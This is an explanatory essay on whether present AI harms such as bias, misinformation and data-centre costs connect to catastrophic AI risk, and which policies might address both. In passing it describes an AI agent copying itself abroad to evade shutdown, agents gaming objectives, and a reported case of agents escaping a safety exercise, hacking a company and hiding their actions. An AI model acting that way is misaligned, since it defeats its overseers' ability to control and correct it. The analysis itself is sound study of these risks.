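Biased AI systems do not cause other systems to become misaligned. They can do enormous damage without making other systems any more likely to escape control. If hospitals and banks removed all bias from their algorithms, AI agents would be as likely as before to game their objectives. Solving misalignment, in turn, would not stop a landlord's biased program from rejecting tenants.

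The health-care algorithm still shows that competent people can train a widely used system on the wrong measure and that ordinary accuracy checks can miss the mistake. Arguments about misalignment need that premise, and a documented example is more useful than a thought experiment about paperclips. But the arguments also need a system that pursues the wrong aim across many situations and keeps doing so when people try to stop it. The algorithm provides no evidence on either point, and its quick repair shows that some wrong objectives are easy to change once somebody finds them.

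The evidence also covers only bias that comes from a wrong objective. A campaigner can't use the bank's accurate predictions or the landlord's instructions in the same way, because those systems did what their owners wanted.

The Anthropic incidents are the best choice for someone with room for only one example of misalignment, as long as they explain the incidents' limits. The health-care algorithm suits a campaign about discrimination in medicine better, because its harm to Black patients is reason enough to act without any prediction about future AI.

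## Testing the link from misinformation to society losing control of AI

A government with the technical means to stop a dangerous AI system might still fail to use them if officials and voters could not agree that the system was dangerous. Slogans such as "If nobody knows what's real, nobody can keep AI under control" express this worry.

The argument has three steps. First, false or manipulative content weakens people's shared knowledge and their trust in those who supply it. Institutions such as parliaments, newspapers and health agencies then notice dangers later and respond to them less well. Finally, another hazard, such as a pandemic, a war or a dangerous AI system, does damage that a better-informed society would have prevented.

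In a hypothetical case, an AI agent copies itself from a company's servers to thousands of computers abroad, and its developers ask governments to help shut those computers down. Forged recordings then spread in which the developers seem to admit that their warning is a publicity stunt. Many voters believe the recordings, legislators hesitate, and the shutdown order comes three weeks late. The agent causes the damage, and the forgeries make it worse by delaying the response. If the agent had stayed on the company's servers, the forgeries would have done little more than embarrass a few developers.

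### Misinformation as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI already in use could indirectly make several catastrophes more likely. They take the idea of a risk factor from Toby Ord. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

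Their argument about misinformation starts with social media companies, which earn money from advertising and so use AI to pick out posts that hold people's attention. These are often the angriest and most divisive posts. Polarised voters then elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and parliaments struggle to pass laws about any serious danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

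Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's clearest case is pandemics. Quarantine, masks and vaccination work only if enough people cooperate, and cooperation depends on trust. They warn that false claims like those that spread widely on social media about COVID-19 and vaccines could do far more harm in a deadlier pandemic.

The connection to AI is less direct. In their diagram of causes, the effects of social media lead to pandemics, climate change and poor political decisions in general. The main path to misaligned AI begins with rivalry between states, which tempts developers to neglect safety. Misinformation affects the control of AI only by making political decisions worse in general. A campaigner who wants a closer link has to explain why a misinformed public would stop regulators from restraining a dangerous system.

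Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote before the release of ChatGPT, so most of their examples concern AI that ranks posts rather than writes them. They present causal pathways without measuring them, and they warn that using their diagram to compare the sizes of the risks would be "speculative at best".

### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh gives social harms a larger role. In her accumulative hypothesis, these harms build up to a collapse, while her decisive hypothesis requires only a single abrupt event.

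She compares the two by tracing how a disturbance would start and spread. In the decisive case, it starts with a single misaligned superintelligence that can reach almost everything, from factories to power grids, so the disruption spreads everywhere. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts the process.

In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each cause problems in their own part of society. These problems amplify one another, and each leaves society less able to correct the next. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does.

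Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, personalised propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and people struggle to tell real documents from forgeries. Criminals have hijacked networks of household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people censor themselves. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and life is much worse overall, although civilisation still functions.

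Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash. People riot, and after years of fakes they no longer trust the authorities trying to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Even in this scenario, misinformation acts mainly as a risk factor. The cyberattack starts the crisis, and the blackouts, economic collapse and wars cause most of the damage. Distrust hinders recovery. A campaigner can therefore cite the scenario to argue that false content would make an emergency harder to survive, but not that deepfakes alone could end civilisation.

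Kasirzadeh does not offer the scenario as a forecast. She claims there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and that it is a mistake to treat social and existential risks separately. She wants researchers to give both kinds of catastrophe equal attention. She thinks governments need both central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that track how smaller harms combine.

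Her claim about plausibility is weaker than it may sound, because two hypotheses can be equally plausible even when both are very unlikely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to the daily use of chatbots, openly describes its own scenario as illustrative, "not evidence that such a trajectory occurs in every system".

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may keep running smoothly but stop serving people. In her account, the institutions break down.

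### An illustration: five hazards and weaker institutions

Suppose a society faces five independent hazards over a century. When its institutions work well, each hazard has a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of escaping all five is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. Now suppose misinformation weakens the institutions enough to raise each hazard's chance to 6%.

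| State of institutions | Chance of catastrophe from each hazard | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Working well | 2% | 9.6% |
| Slightly weaker | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Much weaker | 6% | 26.6% |

The best reason to take risk factors seriously is that one factor can make many hazards more dangerous at once. Misinformation causes none of these catastrophes, but in the last row it nearly triples the overall risk by making all five hazards more dangerous. Removing one hazard entirely from that society would reduce the risk from 26.6% to 21.9%, while repairing its institutions would bring it back to 9.6%.

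All the figures are invented, including the most important one, the rise from 2% to 6% in the chance that a given hazard becomes a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much misinformation would raise that chance. If the chance rose only to 2.1%, the overall risk would barely change.

Misinformation also might not weaken institutions this badly. If there were a 10% chance that it would, and it otherwise did no damage, the overall risk would be about 11.3%. Real hazards also affect one another (a war can spread disease, for example), so simply multiplying the chances would give the wrong answer.

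### Is accumulated harm really existential?

Humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that today's civilisation is more interconnected than any before it, so a collapse in one region could spread everywhere, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can quickly reach the whole world, but not that the world couldn't recover, since trade and travel recovered afterwards.

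Part of this dispute is about what "existential" means. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh would also apply the term to a future in which humanity survives but people's lives go so badly that the outcome is as bad as extinction. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat the definition as partly a choice, since different definitions suit different purposes.

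They also point out that a slow process can still end in extinction, for example if AI systems gathered power gradually and then destroyed humanity all at once. This answers the objection that gradual harm must be mild, but the example depends on AI systems turning against people, and misinformation does not make them do that.

Slow risks are also hard to regulate. Vredenburgh observes that each new AI product may add so little risk that none seems to justify a ban on its own, even if all of them together do. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year of development also makes AI harder to remove from society later, and that a cautious regulator should count this effect.

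### Can anyone test the accumulative account?

It may be impossible to track so many small disruptions and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh treats her account's complexity as an advantage because the world is complex too, and she proposes monitoring, early-warning signals and computer simulations. These are sensible research plans, but they do not yet test her account. The account also allows society to recover for a while as it grows more fragile overall, so a few good years would not count against it. It will be hard to refute until someone specifies how much recovery would be evidence against it.

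Vredenburgh thinks that researchers need ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI, similar to the stress tests that central banks run on banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had been keeping less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that a shock could bring down the whole system. Central banks now test whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock.

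*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also organise against what is happening to them, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as writers did when they went on strike over AI. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does describe citizens who resist surveillance. But their resistance provokes even more surveillance, and her scenario includes no resistance that works.

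### What AI can make people believe

False content usually weakens a society only if enough people encounter it, believe it and act on it to make an institution fail. A study of one of these stages can provide little evidence about the others.

The strongest evidence concerns whether AI can change people's beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models tried to change people's minds on political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by about 16 points, or by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up one month after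 the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. A campaigner who cited these experiments as proof that AI-generated lies persuade people would be misreporting them.

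Two of the results also count against the idea that personalised propaganda will wreck public debate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. People read or watch most false content online, so the figures for conversations probably overstate the effect of that content.

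These experiments ended in May 2025, and AI has improved since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than human experts. But its greater skill in conversation matters only if people talk to it.

### From belief to action

In two later experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant gave their name and email address on a separate website. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*).

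The approaches that changed people's attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing came mainly from existing supporters.

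False content might therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind. Someone who already distrusts vaccines might see a forged report and decide to skip a vaccination appointment. But the experiments did not test decisions that serious. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers paid people to take part, so the results may not extend to people who refuse treatment or ignore an evacuation order.

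### How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for whatever they wanted. For some voters, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

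Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert chatbot shifted support by about one percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The one-point estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

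The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers chose a topic that was easy to bring up and added features to bring it up more often. 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even among people who received the message, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a few sentences in a conversation about something else are much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

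Users of the altered version were also more likely than users of the ordinary version to find the chatbot biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that secretly altered its chatbot this way could lose customers, a kind of corrective feedback that Kasirzadeh's scenario leaves out.

AI persuasion can also strengthen shared knowledge. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. The overall effect of AI persuasion on a society therefore depends on who uses it and for what.

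The experiment suggests that a company would struggle to change many votes by secretly altering a chatbot's instructions. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, although the midterms were a few weeks away. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work even less well in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views. They note, however, that a small effect could still decide a close race. They kept the chatbot's arguments restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

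The experiment provides much less evidence about AI-generated fakes, because it did not test a forged video or an invented news story. To learn whether such a fake changed an election, researchers would have to compare the votes of people who saw it with the votes of similar people who did not. Counting the fakes in circulation does not measure their effect on votes. Claims that fakes decided an election need such a comparison, and so do claims that they made no difference.

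### Where the evidence stops

None of these experiments tested whether persuasion goes on to make institutions fail. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give reasons to expect polarised and misinformed societies to respond badly to danger, but they do not measure how badly. The step from persuasion to institutional failure is the weakest in the argument, and evidence about it could support or undermine the argument.

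A small change in public opinion might not affect an institution. A regulator with the legal power to test an AI model can do so whatever voters believe about deepfakes. But false content could harm an institution even if it persuaded nobody. Officials lose time if they have to check whether every warning is a forgery, and a company could dismiss a genuine recording of its model's behaviour as a fake. Experiments that measure only attitudes would miss both problems.

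A government could begin to fill the gap with a stress test like those for banks. It might give several teams of officials the same simulated emergency, in which an AI system has escaped its developers' control, and send forged reports to half the teams. It could then compare how long each team took to confirm the danger and order a shutdown. The exercise would show whether false content delays a response, but not how much the delay raises the chance of catastrophe. For now, a campaigner can honestly say that false content could slow our response to a dangerous AI system, but that nobody knows by how much.

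## Checking whether both concerns share causes and remedies

A campaigner can argue that job loss, bias, misinformation and catastrophic risk share a source, without claiming that the first three lead to catastrophe. PauseAI, for example, blames the race between AI companies for both layoffs and dangerous systems. If these problems do share a source, people who disagree about which harm matters most should still want many of the same laws.

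### The common-cause argument

The fullest version of the argument starts from the premise that AI does damage only because people choose to build and use it. If developers stopped making more powerful systems and customers switched off the existing ones, both biased decisions by AI and the risk of an AI takeover would end. A few companies make most of these choices. They compete with one another under weak oversight, and they keep the profits while everyone else bears the risk.

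People who argue this way conclude that the main scientific dispute between AI ethics and AI safety has little political importance. If language models are crude imitators of human text, companies are using talk of superintelligence to excuse the harm their systems do. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, the proposed remedy is to end the companies' power to decide alone, with tools such as competition law, lawsuits and limits on computing power.

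AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an estimate that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make its new data centres profitable. The institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that the need for this revenue pushes AI firms towards "increasingly toxic business models". The same pressure could lead a developer to release a model before finishing its safety tests. In that case, easing the pressure would reduce both problems.

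### When one company causes two separate problems

Two problems can come from the same company without having the same cause. A car maker might underpay its cleaners and sell cars with faulty brakes, but raising the cleaners' wages would not fix the brakes. To show a shared cause, a critic would have to find something that led to both problems, such as an owner who cuts every cost.

Many present harms don't come from the leading AI companies. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm trained it to predict cost for reasons unrelated to the race to build superintelligence. Employers decide whether to replace their staff with AI, and a landlord can discriminate using a very simple program.

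A catastrophe could also come from a dangerous system that a government builds in a military laboratory, where competition law does not reach. It could also involve an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run and alter their own copies. Restraining the developer afterwards would not stop someone from using a copy to help make a pathogen. Defenders of the common-cause argument can reply that someone, usually a company, had to train the model first. That is a good reason to regulate companies, but regulating them won't address models already in circulation or those that governments build for themselves.

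The argument also combines powerful companies, competition and weak oversight, but a remedy for one can make another worse. If regulators split the largest AI company into three, each new firm would have less power, but more firms would be racing. If a government merged all its country's developers into one national project, the domestic race would end, but the new institution would be more powerful than any of the old companies. So someone who fears concentrated power and someone who fears a race could want opposite policies.

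Weak oversight is the shared cause that fits the most cases, since a regulator could have checked both the hospital's algorithm and a badly tested frontier model. But people can blame almost any harm on the lack of a rule against it, so the claim is useful only when someone names a rule and shows that it would help with both problems.

### Backing one law for different reasons

People can agree on a rule without agreeing about causes. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend that researchers worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term harms make an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on a practical measure that leaves deeper disagreements unresolved. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Stix and Maas think they are most suitable when the underlying dispute looks intractable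 and the practical problem is urgent.

For example, one group might support a law against AI-generated disinformation to protect voters now. Another might support it because a misinformed society would respond badly to a dangerous AI system. Stix and Maas suggest that the two communities could also cooperate on military AI and on norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with historical examples. Scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete policy goals, and they helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, which may have weakened their influence. A few selected cases can't show that unity or division caused these outcomes, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they are assuming a united front has more influence.

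They also describe how these agreements can break down when the parties don't know what they still disagree about. Suppose two groups campaign together for compulsory testing, and a new model passes every test for discrimination but gives useful advice on making weapons. One group might accept its release while the other wants to stop it. The groups could reduce this risk by telling each other beforehand what would make them leave the coalition.

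An early agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The parties may also agree on wording without agreeing on what it requires. Stix and Maas give the example "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which everyone can sign because it requires nothing in particular. They recommend agreeing on specific measures instead, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

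### Seven remedies compared

The table gives this reference's own assessment of seven measures.

| Remedy | What it does for a present harm | What it does for catastrophic risk | What it costs either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Can reveal a pattern, such as one hiring tool rejecting disabled applicants at many firms | Can give early warning of models that evade their developers' controls | Ethics groups gain little if the law counts only disasters. Safety groups may miss a warning among thousands of minor reports. |
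| Independent audits | Can find discrimination that a company's own accuracy checks miss | Can find dangerous abilities before release | The two kinds of audit compete for money and access, and a pass can give false reassurance. |
| Liability | Compensates some victims and gives companies a reason to take care | Discourages recklessness, but no company could pay for a catastrophe | Victims may face long and expensive cases. Safety groups get a remedy that works mostly after the damage. |
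| Bias testing | Finds unequal treatment so that developers can correct it | Does very little, unless a test happens to expose a wrong objective | Safety groups spend effort on something that barely affects their main concern. Ethics groups risk a narrow test that misses other injustices. |
| Limits on open weights | Make it harder to use new models for fraud or sexual fakes | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but cannot recall published models | Ethics researchers lose models that they can inspect freely. Safety researchers lose them too, and large companies gain power. |
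| Data-centre moratorium | Spares communities new demands on power, water and land | May slow the training of larger models if companies cannot build elsewhere | Communities give up construction work and possible tax revenue. Safety groups rely on allies who might settle for cleaner data centres. |
| Ban on superintelligence | Does little about systems already in use, unless the definition covers them | Could prevent the most dangerous systems if governments can recognise them and other countries join | Ethics groups spend political influence on a future danger. Safety groups may lose support if the definition is too broad. |

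Incident reporting is the best candidate for a shared remedy because one reporting system can collect both kinds of case. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" to include both serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A law that counted only deaths and large financial losses would miss most discrimination.

Audits for bias and audits for catastrophic risk require different methods and expertise. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. That comparison doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Testing for that requires biologists and access to the model before its release. One agency could oversee both audits, but the result of one would be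 almost no help in predicting the result of the other.

Liability also depends on which harms the law recognises. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injuries, damaged property or lost data, but not for discrimination alone. An applicant rejected by a biased program would have to use anti-discrimination law instead.

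The clearest attempt to prevent a catastrophe directly is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

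The definition's breadth is a problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Current models match people at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how many are enough for the ban to apply. If the ban covered current models, it would affect present harms far more than its name suggests, but it would also take away tools people rely on.

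The sponsors' summary does not specifically address discrimination, wages or compensation for people AI has already harmed. A campaigner asking a union to support this bill should therefore present it mainly as protection against a future danger.

### Why communities reject data centres

Data centres are a useful test of the common-cause argument because people already oppose them for very different reasons. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, report complaints about electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies. Some people at local meetings also have existential fears about AI. In Box Elder County, Utah, which voted heavily for Donald Trump, residents worry that a 40,000-acre project would harm the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres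 to protect air, water and public health. A national Gallup poll found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans oppose building AI data centres in their area.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (TechRadar, *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

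In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites a count by another organisation, Relae, which found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae counted only cancellations, whereas Data Center Watch includes delays, so these figures should not be added together or read as a trend.

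The sums are large, but the industry spends much more. Forecasts cited by Teirstein and Yoder put the 2026 AI infrastructure spending of just four technology companies at $670 billion. Even the record $130 billion is only about a fifth of that, and companies would have spread the cost of those projects over several years.

### The dispute over environmental claims

The AI Now Institute says a single data centre can use as much water as a city of 50,000 people. It also cites a forecast that data centres' share of American electricity will triple to 12% by 2030. But on the same page, it argues that forecasters tend to overestimate electricity demand and that data centres often request power from several utilities without using it all. The forecast and these objections could both be partly true, but a campaigner who quotes the 12% should also mention the objections.

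Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash* concludes that the worst-case figures for water use are overblown, though real concerns remain. It also quotes the writer Jeremiah Johnson complaining that people are about twice as likely to approve of a nearby coal plant as a nearby data centre, although coal plants use more water and pollute more. His comparison is fair for local effects but less fair for total pollution, because a data centre may be the reason a coal plant stays open. The AI Now Institute reports that states are keeping some coal plants running solely for data centres.

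National averages can't settle a local dispute. A data centre that uses a tiny share of the country's water could still strain one town's supply, while another could have little effect because it stands beside a large river and recycles its cooling water. Residents need figures for the project proposed near them, but often can't get them because developers have asked council members to sign non-disclosure agreements. Gizmodo blames this secrecy for much of the distrust and doubts that better publicity would overcome that distrust.

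A campaigner who mainly fears human extinction may be tempted to repeat an alarming figure about a data centre's water use because it could stop the project. If the figure is wrong, the campaigner has misled local residents.

### Whether refusing a data centre reduces AI risk

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The environmental group Food & Water Watch supports the same bill for different reasons, which makes this an example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The form letter in the group's *Congress* asks politicians to vote for the bill because of water, energy costs, the climate and disruption to communities, and does not mention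 extinction.

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* combines demands about present harms with demands about catastrophic risk. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that met certain conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before release, checking for threats to working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, keep new data centres from raising household bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject them.

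This keeps the allies together only as long as all the conditions must be met before the moratorium is lifted. Suppose Congress offered to lift it for any data centre that ran on new solar power, paid all its own costs and had local consent. Many residents would have what they wanted. Someone worried about superintelligence would have gained almost nothing, because running a data centre on solar power doesn't make the models trained there any safer.

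A local refusal has a weaker effect on AI than a national moratorium would. Suppose a company plans ten data centres of equal size and local governments refuse three. If the company finds new sites for two of them, it ends up with 10% less capacity than it planned, rather than 30%. If it finds sites for all three, the refusals have only delayed it. Counts of blocked projects don't record whether companies build elsewhere, so they don't measure how much total construction has fallen. Companies can also fight refusals in court, and TechRadar reports that some have begun to win.

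Even a real shortage of computing power might not reduce catastrophic risk much. A company could cut its free chatbot before cutting research on more powerful models. It might also look for ways to train the same model with fewer chips. The strongest case for a safety benefit is that a shortage would delay dangerous systems, but the delay would help only if developers and governments used the time to make those systems safer.

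Construction could also move abroad. The moratorium bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The ban would make moving harder, but it would not stop construction in a country that made its own chips. A county council can't impose export controls, so it has no similar way to stop a company from building overseas.

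National action has become more plausible since the spring, but it remains a long way off. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance, and Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported little support in Congress for a moratorium in July. In the November midterms, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Two weeks later, some leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

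According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the coalition now stretches from Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, but it may not last. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that the campaign reminds him of the early fight over fracking, when many Republicans were also opposed. After New York banned fracking in 2014, he expected other states to follow, but the issue became partisan and only five states now have a ban.

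### Resilience or restricted access

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should respond to catastrophic risks mainly by making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover. They oppose drastic restrictions on AI, warning that such measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse.

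*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, explains why these approaches conflict. Restricting access relies on a single chokepoint. This worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open weights, control access to commercial models and license new releases. If one breakthrough then made models much cheaper to train, the restrictions could fail all at once, in a society that had neglected its other defences.

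Resilience means spreading those defences across many organisations. A hospital can fix flaws in its software before anyone attacks it, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. They could also help with present harms, since a hospital with better security is safer from ordinary criminals.

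Thompson thinks AI is different because it develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee, which makes it hard to prepare the right defence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens largely accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology.

Recent events also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws, and that defenders learned to use them. But people still had to carry out the attacks. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Defenders can use agents too, but they now have to prepare for attacks that no person ordered.

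Relying on resilience also means assuming that society will survive its first failures and learn from them. That is reasonable for cyberattacks on hospitals, but not for an irreversible catastrophe. The case for restriction is stronger when the harm can't be undone, even if some people would get around the restrictions.

The conflict is partly about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that temporarily limiting access might give defenders time to prepare, though they expect only a few months. A government could use those months to fix hospital software and screen DNA orders. It would have to choose between restricting access and strengthening defenses only if it lacked the money or attention for both, or if the restrictions hampered defenders. Limits on open weights could hamper them by taking useful models away from small security teams.

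Restrictions mainly burden AI companies and their customers, while resilience requires hospitals, schools and taxpayers to pay for protection against products they didn't build. AI ethics researchers could fairly call that unjust, though a tax on AI developers could cover some of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people on both sides of their debate support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, so a coalition could start with those policies without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.

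## How AI ethics and AI safety divided, and what joint work exists

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Until recently, he said, he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, retells the story and finds the remark exaggerated, though less so than he would like. The hostility needs explaining because both communities want companies to disclose more and governments to regulate AI better.

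### Separate origins and early peacemakers

The two communities have different academic roots. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a research programme for engineers. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, strongly influenced AI safety. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

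The complaint that one concern distracts from the other dates back to at least 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in Nature that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They called for research on how AI systems affect everyone involved, at every stage from design to regulation.

Several researchers then tried to reconcile the two groups. In 2018, Seth Baum proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" work together because both wanted AI to benefit society, while many AI researchers were mainly interested in the intellectual challenge. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. For example, if a government lets agencies use programs that nobody can explain, it may find it harder to demand explanations once those programs are more powerful.

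In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for merging four separate questions: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, someone might study an ordinary system because its effects could last for generations. Their criticism was sensible, but it reached mostly academics, and the argument soon moved to newspapers and open letters.

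### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on AI labs to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected the damage the industry was already doing.

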